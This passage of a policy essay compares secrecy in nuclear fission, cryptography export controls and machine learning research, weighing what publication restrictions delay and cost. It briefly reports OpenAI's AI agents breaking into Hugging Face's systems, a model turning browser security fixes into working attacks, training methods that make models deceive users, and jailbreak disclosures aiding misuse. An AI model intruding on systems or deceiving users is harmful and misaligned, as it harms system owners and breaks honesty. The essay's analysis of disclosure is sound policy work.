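Secrecy also cut off criticism among officials. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Groves won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked the secret facts. Groves expected the American monopoly to last a long time. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, like Szilard, thought the Soviet Union could obtain good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. President Truman accepted Groves's forecast, which proved badly wrong.

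Secrecy also hampered military planners. A January 1946 plan listed 17 Soviet cities and called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, but the army kept the number from the officers writing the plans.

This evidence comes from government archives and is strong, but Groves caused some of the harm. He was unusually ambitious and controlled the secrets and access to them. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps governments cooperate, because it lets leaders make concessions their own public would punish.

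### Was it secrecy or the shortage of material?

Groves's forecast assumed that the United States and Britain could keep control of the world's uranium. They had been buying up the ore, and in December 1945 Groves put their share of output at 97%. But low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control the supply, and Groves was wrong about how long the shortage would last. Even so, the purchases made uranium harder for the Soviet Union to get, and the shortage probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than secrecy did.

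In Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs, 60% went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that mainly enriched uranium, and 20% to Hanford. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4%. Ord points out that cost isn't the same as difficulty, because a few rare scientists can matter more than their salaries suggest. But any rival would have had to build plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford, however much it knew.

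The Soviet timetable supports the same conclusion. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In those four years it had to find uranium, make very pure graphite and build reactors. This work employed hundreds of thousands of people by the late 1940s, including construction workers, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The reactor that made the plutonium started only in June 1948, and Kurchatov estimated that uranium captured in Germany had already saved about a year. Physics Today recounts that when Kurchatov brought Stalin the plutonium for the first bomb, it was all the plutonium the country had.

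The case for secrecy is strongest for the years before Hiroshima. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, and corrected the error only after spies reported otherwise in 1943. Spies also told them about plutonium. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could work, since no government wanted to spend a fortune on a failure, and the United States revealed that secret when it used the weapon.

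Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. If so, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the Soviet lag from four years to five or six.

The hydrogen bomb gives a rough check, because this time the design did not leak. Fuchs had passed on some early American ideas, but Holloway found that they were misleading and that the Soviet team worked out its own design. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Secrecy therefore delayed a rival that already had good physicists and fissile material by three years at most.

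Britain had scientists at Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. It was also poorer and did not push its programme as hard as Stalin pushed his, so the difficulty of getting fissile material doesn't fully explain the delay. Political choice matters even more in explaining why many countries that could have built a bomb never did. For a country that wanted one, though, getting the material was the hardest part, and secrecy probably caused the longest delays when it concealed cheaper ways of making it, such as centrifuges.

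### The conditions behind the record

Nuclear secrecy at first forced few private firms to give up a product or a market, because the government owned nearly everything important in the field, ran the plants, paid the scientists and was the only lawful customer for a bomb. Secrecy became harder to sustain once companies wanted to build power stations, and in 1954 Congress revised the law to let them do so.

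The scarcity of fissile material made up for failures of secrecy. Spies took thousands of pages out of the Manhattan Project. If the drawings had been enough to build a bomb, the leaks would have ended the American monopoly almost at once, and the physicists' sacrifices would have achieved very little.

The first important use of fission was a weapon, developed during a war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". The prospect of a bomb led scientists to accept losses they would otherwise have refused. Secrecy in fusion research had no such justification once the fear that fusion could produce bomb material faded, and three rival governments opened the research within days of one another.

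Finally, the field was small. One editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly every important American physics paper, so Breit could organise national censorship by writing letters. The 1939 scheme had needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, and it failed because the one in Paris refused.

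## What cryptography controls cost open research, and why

No law made ideas about cryptography secret from birth, so the US government tried to control them with arms-export rules, patent law and persuasion.

In older ciphers the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message, so two people have to share a key before they can write to each other in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this called public-key cryptography, which gives each person a pair of keys. Anyone can use your public key to scramble a message to you, but only your private key will unscramble it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built a working system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year later. It works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but can't feasibly work back from the product to the primes.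 Strangers could now communicate in secret, and the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Mitchel Wallerstein, 1982) adds that a published paper might alert a government to weaknesses in its existing ciphers, or expose weaknesses in American ones. Some American encoding machines still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War.

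The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. It regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Mathematicians at GCHQ, the agency's British counterpart, had found the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret, so researchers working openly had to rediscover them.

### A letter and two secrecy orders, 1977–1978

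In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in a letter that publishing articles on encryption could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern weapons exports. The IEEE published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present more. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

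Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was lawful but warned that Hellman himself could go to jail if a court disagreed. The lawyer also advised against letting graduate students speak, since Stanford might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. In October Hellman gave the talks himself while his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig stood on the stage. Nobody prosecuted them, so the direct loss was limited to two students not presenting their own work. The ideas were already spreading by then, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a report on Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's system.

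The government had a stronger power under the patent system, where it could order inventors to keep their work secret. George Davida's university, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the Seattle engineers' order in October.

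Some of the NSA's own specialists had opposed the Seattle order, according to a declassified agency history quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and communications-security offices thought the invention did not need classifying, and one official noted that the technique was already too public to suppress. But the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security". A blog comment is a weak source, but the passage it quotes is specific and names the officials.

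The legal basis for censoring papers was also weak. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a nonbinding Justice Department memo of May 1978 that called the arms rules unconstitutional insofar as they stopped private researchers from disclosing their own ideas. Inman then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but according to the NSA's history his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

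### Voluntary review, from 1981

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-person committee or publish anyway. One member, Davida, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

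The NSA objected to few papers. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 it had handled about 46 and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) gives a figure of 25 submissions, taken from a congressional hearing in March 1982, so Wallerstein's number may be a later count. In 1989 the agency put its approval rate at about 93%, according to the news report *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*.

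Accounts of how well the scheme worked conflict. Pierce thought it had already failed by 1984 because researchers were ignoring it. That is hard to reconcile with 46 submissions from a field that, by Wallerstein's count, published fewer than 100 papers a year. Inman recalled that the review lasted a decade and broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), part of a study by an expert committee, describes the scheme as still in effect. It also finds no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research, and the field's rapid growth supports that finding.

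The NSA's interest in the field disrupted some grants. One scientist turned down a National Science Foundation grant for fear that the NSA would control the work. In the summer of 1980, the NSA objected to the foundation funding proposals from Adleman and Rivest, and offered to discuss supporting them itself. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results. The foundation eventually funded both men, but Rivest's grant came more than a year after the NSA's objection, partly because MIT had to negotiate the grant's secrecy terms.

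Researchers in companies were more exposed than professors. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by Merkle, who now worked there, after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer, got a copy from a reviewer and distributed it. He said people close to Xerox had told him that the company feared for its business with the agency. Xerox denied that the NSA had pressured it.

The arms rules could still seriously harm research when officials chose to enforce them. Pierce notes that in August 1982, three government departments threatened sanctions to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego. Cryptographers escaped this treatment partly because they had won over the press and a Justice Department memo supported their position.

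### Encryption as a munition

Foley separates controls on cryptography research from controls on products, though people often speak of "the failure of crypto controls" as a single event. The attempt to control academic papers had largely failed by the early 1980s. Control of products lasted until about 2000, because the law already gave the government power over arms exports.

Encryption was on the US Munitions List, so a company needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on each decision. Officials made exceptions for banks and, in 1992, for mass-market software with weak keys. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The 1992 terms allowed 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion keys. They also capped the public keys that programs use to set up a connection at 512 bits. (Public keys have to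 be much longer to give the same protection.)

A National Research Council committee reported in *Export Controls* (1996) that it had found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and that the number was most likely a political compromise. By then outsiders had shown how little protection 40 bits gave. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to find the key to a test message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. A few months later an MIT undergraduate did the same with one $83,000 computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would have taken roughly 2,750 years.

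The NSA maintained that the export rules did no harm at home. In written answers to Abernathy, published in *The NSA Papers* (1992), it said that it approved over 90% of the encryption products referred to it and knew of no American firm that the rules had stopped from making or using encryption in the United States. But companies told the National Research Council that they did not apply for approval when informal talks suggested a refusal, so the approval rate leaves out many of the products that the rules blocked.

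### What the licences cost

The best-documented harm was to Americans, whom the rules were not supposed to affect. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States but limited the downloadable version to 40-bit keys, because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the downloadable version than the boxed one. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't. The committee concluded that export controls had weakened many products sold in the United States. Even the FBI, which did not want encryption to spread, told the committee that the controls might have slowed its spread there.

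The rules also deterred work they did not prohibit. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of computer users, contained a little code for keeping messages secret. Products that only checked identity were exempt, but most sites that distributed Kerberos stripped out all its cryptographic code to be safe. As far as the committee knew, nobody had asked for a formal ruling on a version without the secrecy feature. Small companies, which lacked lawyers to deal with the licensing process, were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

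Estimates of lost sales are much less reliable. The National Research Council collected several from industry groups:

| Estimate | Who put it forward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million in known losses in 1993 | Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | Firms often can't tell why they lost a sale |
| $6–9 billion of revenue at risk, as of 1993 | Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk is not revenue lost |
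| $3–6 billion a year at risk by 2000 | Computer Systems Policy Project | A forecast by companies with an interest in the result |

The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum, but the losses would have been only part of the market. Individual cases are more convincing evidence of losses. When an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

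In return, the government got some delay. The committee judged that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign firms offered software with encryption built in. But few people used encryption in the United States either, so lack of interest explains some of the delay. Inman later said that foreigners had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had feared, and that if he had the decision again, he would care more about how quickly encryption could protect companies' secrets.

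### Clipper, *Bernstein* and the end of the controls

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key to it, and police with a warrant could combine the halves and listen. Many companies were willing to make or sell Clipper products because the government might then ease export rules. Nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the plan, and few people ever used the chip.

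Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and a program that carried it out, and to discuss both at open meetings. In February 1995 he challenged the arms export rules in court, arguing that their licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. That December she ruled that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to source code. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a binding precedent.

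Another judge had dismissed a similar challenge in March 1996. Philip Karn had asked to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book and refused the disk. Officials had a reason, since even the extra step of typing in the code might slow an adversary or introduce errors, but academics treated the decision as a joke.

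The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. At first, companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. The department dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government. *Bernstein* and the growth of internet commerce, which needed strong encryption everywhere, both added to the pressure for change.

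### Weak keys return in 2015

Software written under the old limits stayed in use long after 2000. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, programmers included "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad, which had weaker encryption. Many servers still accepted these methods in 2015.

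In March of that year, a team that included researchers at Microsoft and INRIA, a French computing institute, announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could change the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, the maximum under the 1992 terms, and a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 worth of rented computing. Logjam, announced in May, used a similar trick to force connections onto a weak form of Diffie and Hellman's method. About 8% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to Logjam.

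Researchers demonstrated the attacks, and the weak keys existed only to satisfy export rules, so neither the flaws nor their origin is in doubt. The damage is unknown because an attacker could have read a connection this way without leaving a trace. Programmers share the blame because they had 15 years to remove the export-grade methods and did not. Still, people who had never bought an exported product became vulnerable because of a limit the government had abandoned.

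### Why products suffered more than papers

Four conditions explain most of this record. One is that strong encryption needed no scarce material that a government could withhold. The National Research Council noted that officials could control encryption hardware much as they controlled other weapons, but a disk of encryption software looks like any other disk and can be copied a million times. Philip Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email, PGP, spread worldwide after somebody posted it online. The Justice Department investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges.

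Foreign companies could also supply encryption, because the research was public and they could build their own versions of American ciphers. One survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but that number overstates the competition. The committee read brochures for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses, including a British one that accepted keys a single character long. Capable governments did not need such products because they designed their own ciphers.

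The controls affected so many people because encryption had become a mass-market product. In the 1970s governments bought most encryption, so restricting sales affected few other people. By the 1990s it was a feature of ordinary software, and American software companies made about half their sales abroad. Supporting two versions of a product cost more than supporting one, so many companies sold everybody the version with encryption weak enough to export.

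Finally, users can trust a cipher only after capable people have tried and failed to break it. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so outside experts could not rule out a hidden weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in how the system handled keys. The NSA's secret expertise did sometimes help. Although the agency pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, the government's public cipher of the 1970s, it also suggested changes that seem to have protected the cipher against an attack that few outsiders then knew about. Outsiders couldn't tell whether those changes strengthened or weakened the cipher, and for years many suspected that the agency had planted a weakness.

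## Machine learning is already widely published

People who oppose secrecy in machine learning often say that it comes too late. The argument is short:

1. The methods for building capable models are public.
2. Nobody can recall knowledge once it is public.
3. Therefore secrecy would burden researchers and keep nothing from a rival.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the knowledge that is public today is all that a rival will need in the future. A rule cannot withdraw what researchers have already published, but it can reduce what they publish from now on. How much that achieves depends on how quickly the existing knowledge goes out of date.

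Nuclear fission, like machine learning today, had already been published by 1940. It had been in the journals for a year, but Fermi's unpublished measurement of carbon's neutron absorption still mattered because the German reactor programme had got the figure wrong.

Published machine learning knowledge goes out of date quickly. In August 2024, a laboratory could have learned how to build a fluent chatbot from public papers and models, but it would not have found a complete recipe for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI began selling such models the next month.

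Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers deciding whether to publish a paper should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than consider only their own paper. A single paper adds little to what is already published, and another team may publish the same result soon, so a researcher will usually see little point in withholding it. But if every researcher reasons this way, nobody withholds anything.

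Cutting the flow of published research would probably also slow the field down. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how records improve in contests. When everyone can see the best solution, anyone can refine it, but when its owner hides it, others have to reach the same level on their own. The study tests this on a series of programming contests whose organisers at first showed all solutions and later hid them for two days. The effect of openness may be smaller in frontier AI, because contestants can easily try out a rival's program, while someone who reads about a new training method may need thousands of chips to use it. Advocates of a halt would welcome the slowdown, but a government that only wanted to stay ahead of a rival would have to count it as a drawback.

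### How much of frontier practice is public?

The basic methods of machine learning are described in textbooks and implemented in free software. The leading companies' current work is much less public, and several kinds of evidence suggest that it is becoming more secret.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or length of training for several of their largest systems. A competitor would need all of this to copy one of these models.

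Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before, partly because several indicators were stricter. The total also covers information that would not help anyone build a model, such as how companies report on the use of their products. More relevantly, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

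Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used to publish much of its best work. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a public paper. By April 2025 the laboratory was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher there said they could not imagine it releasing the transformer papers now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

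Younger companies publish little in journals. John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how scientists work, searched with colleagues for papers led by staff at 317 AI start-ups that had been valued at over $1 billion. More than half of the companies had never produced one, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had led five or more papers. The count is good evidence that start-ups avoid scientific journals, but weaker evidence that they keep their methods secret, because it leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies often announce their results.

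Even open-weight models usually come with only part of the method used to make them, so someone who downloads one can run and alter it but can't make another from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A Swiss public consortium, however, did release the weights, data and training code of its national model.

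The foundational methods of machine learning are public, but companies already keep most of their newest work secret to protect their business. A government that required secrecy would therefore not be introducing it to an open field.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The companies already keep secrets, so the lag between their models and open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long secrecy delays others.

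*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

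Other estimates depend on what the researchers tested. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI tracks the gap and finds a longer lag in hacking skills than in general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests with those on eight private ones, whose questions developers don't have.

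| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months; 6 for US models |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills of an open-weight model from June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

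The difference between public and private tests suggests that open-weight models do better on questions their developers could prepare for. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far those models lag. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff consider their companies' newest models too dangerous to release. The gap between the best private model and the best open-weight one must therefore be larger than these estimates, but outsiders can't say by how much.

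Secrecy explains only part of the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at over ten times the combined spending of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, so some followers would trail even if they knew every method. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the gains in algorithmic efficiency stays inside the companies that made them, and that technology spreads more slowly than people often assume.

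The secrecy that produces this lag is also far from complete, because the companies sell access to their models and a rival can use that access to copy some of their ability through distillation. A government that banned selling access as well as publishing papers might gain more than a few months. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American law would not stop their makers from releasing the next one.

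Once a developer has released a model's weights, almost certainly nobody can recall them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier, and no inspector could find every copy. Trying to withdraw information can also draw attention to it, as may have happened when Soviet scientists compared two editions of the Smyth Report.

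### Skill that papers do not convey

A published method is less useful to people who lack the skill to apply it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on the history of bomb programmes and the recollections of designers. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and so copied in documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which spreads mainly through practice and working alongside people who have it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes these definitions.

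Their best example comes from the Manhattan Project, where the physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

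MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, the world would lose part of the knowledge, even with every document still in the archive. A country that wanted the bomb again would have to partly reinvent it, so in that qualified sense people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

The history of bomb programmes doesn't show how much of their difficulty came from tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a programme needs, including fissile material, money, a test site and institutions that can run a large construction project. A programme may have been slow because it lacked any of these.

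Machine learning also relies on tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer can tell when an expensive training run is going wrong, or guess which of a hundred published improvements will still help on a model a thousand times larger. Papers seldom explain how to do either. Tacit knowledge gives the leading laboratories some protection, but probably less than it gave Los Alamos.

Machine learning engineers can practice more easily than bomb designers could. An engineer can train a small model in hours, see what went wrong and try again, whereas a bomb designer needed scarce plutonium and a test site for a full trial. Engineers also turn much of their skill into code, such as programs that clean data or restart failed runs automatically, and anyone who has those programs benefits from that skill. Rivals can hire the people who have the skills that aren't in the code.

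People can use a released model without the tacit knowledge needed to build it. The skill that went into training is stored in its weights, a computer file that counts as explicit knowledge under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Anyone who downloads the file needs only a suitable computer and ordinary software to run the model. A lack of tacit knowledge can still slow down someone who wants to build a better one.

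The need for skill gained through practice may help a prohibition more than it helps secrecy. Engineers inside the leading companies keep practising and training newcomers under secrecy, but their skill would fade under a long ban on frontier research, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of bomb designers. The papers, code and weights already in circulation would remain, so a covert project would start with much more than an archive of bomb drawings.

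### Learning that something is possible

A rival can also learn from a result whose method nobody has published. Such a result is an existence proof, meaning that it shows something can be done but not how, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb.

A more recent example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, introduced in September 2024. OpenAI published o1's test scores and said it had used reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good outputs. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind o1.

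DeepSeek also published its method, so a result that OpenAI had kept secret became public in just over four months. DeepSeek's researchers gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites the episode as evidence that researchers can reproduce a breakthrough from very little information. It concludes that governments might need to classify AI research in a few extremely dangerous areas but should not make classification their main strategy.

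DeepSeek was certainly fast, but the reason is less clear. It may already have been trying the same idea, in which case o1 only confirmed that the idea worked. Its researchers may also have learned from o1's answers. And the company already had a strong model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* rates DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, about level with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model before o1. A company without a strong model, skilled staff and thousands of chips could have read the same announcement and produced nothing comparable.

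Knowing that an idea works is still very valuable to a company with the means to act on it, because companies are reluctant to spend a year and a lot of money on something that may fail. After OpenAI released o1, a manager at any large AI company could fund work on reasoning models knowing that somebody had succeeded and roughly where to look. DeepSeek already had what it needed to build a reasoning model, while the Soviet Union, which had learned as much about the bomb from Hiroshima, still had to find uranium and build reactors.

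Prepublication review would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI showed that such a model was possible when it began selling one. To hide that fact, a government would have to keep the model off the market and stop people from talking about it. Stopping people from talking is already difficult. When Mills reported on models too dangerous to release, every competitor learned that such models existed.

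### Does public scrutiny make a technology safer?

People who worry that secrecy makes a technology less safe usually cite the history of cryptography. The flaw in the Clipper chip showed that outsiders can find faults a system's designers have missed. If that lesson applies to machine learning, even successful secrecy does some harm to security, because such faults are more likely to go unnoticed.

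Cryptographers design a cipher to be safe even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, so they can publish the method and invite attacks without making messages less secure. A machine learning model has no equivalent of the key, so the same reasoning does not apply to publishing its weights. Publishing them gives everyone the model's capabilities, including people who want to misuse them.

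Shevlane and Dafoe examined a closely related habit, borrowing ideas from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the manufacturer before the public. OpenAI's critics borrowed from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was pointless. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news, released it so that others could develop defences.

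Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders only if they can put a remedy in place at reasonable cost.

Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. An attacker could well have found the flaw without help. At the other extreme, a published centrifuge design would help a country enrich uranium without helping its neighbour build a better bunker.

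People who misuse AI often exploit human habits rather than flaws in code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. Software that detects fakes may not solve the problem either. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more often than publishing software flaws does.

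The best reply comes from what has changed since 2020. One of the main fears about AI today is that it will help people break into computers, and in that case the target is software that programmers can patch. Defenders also need capable models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

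But a fast patch no longer guarantees safety. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later version of the same model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using the fixes to find the flaws. Some defenders are also slow to adapt. In reply to Delangue, the critic Papadatos argued that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

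Giving a model to defenders first is a compromise between secrecy and release. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms early access to a frontier model. The extra flaws these firms reported were new discoveries, not a backlog, and software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is encouraging, but the study does not cover how soon users installed the fixes. If attackers get a comparable model six months later, early access also gives defenders that time to find and repair flaws.

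The reply is even stronger for faults in the models themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, not with errors or dangerous behaviour that the developer has overlooked. When outsiders find such a fault in a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can fix it for every user at once, which nobody can do for all the copies of an open-weight model. Scrutiny can therefore be most useful for closed models, provided that their owners let outsiders test them and publish the results.

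Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves say that one benefit of openness is that the public can see what laboratories are doing.

### Safety findings and capability gains

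To scrutinize models, the public mostly needs findings about how they fail, whereas a rival trying to catch up mostly needs findings about how to make them more capable. A rule could treat the two differently. If a company publishes its discovery that a training method makes models deceive their users, other companies can avoid the method. Publishing a way to train a model for half the cost helps everyone build more powerful models, including people who take no precautions.

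Companies already seem to make some such distinction. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. They found that the companies' research increasingly focuses on testing models and aligning them with their developers' intentions before release. The companies may not publish their most worrying findings, however, since a firm that blocks papers for making its products look bad is likely to hold back some safety results too.

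The distinction is also hard to apply in borderline cases. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A description of how users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards helps the developer fix the weakness, but it also helps others misuse the model until the fix is made. Even a test report can be an existence proof, because rivals who read that a model can break into a well-defended network learn that such a model is possible.

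Reviewers could handle many of these cases by withholding details for a limited time. A company can publish that a fault exists, how it tested for the fault and how to reduce it, but delay the exact instructions for exploiting it. It can also report that a model is dangerous without explaining how it trained the model. Others would still learn that such a fault or model is possible, but outsiders could check the safety claim without being told how to exploit the fault or reproduce the model.

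### What secrecy can still delay

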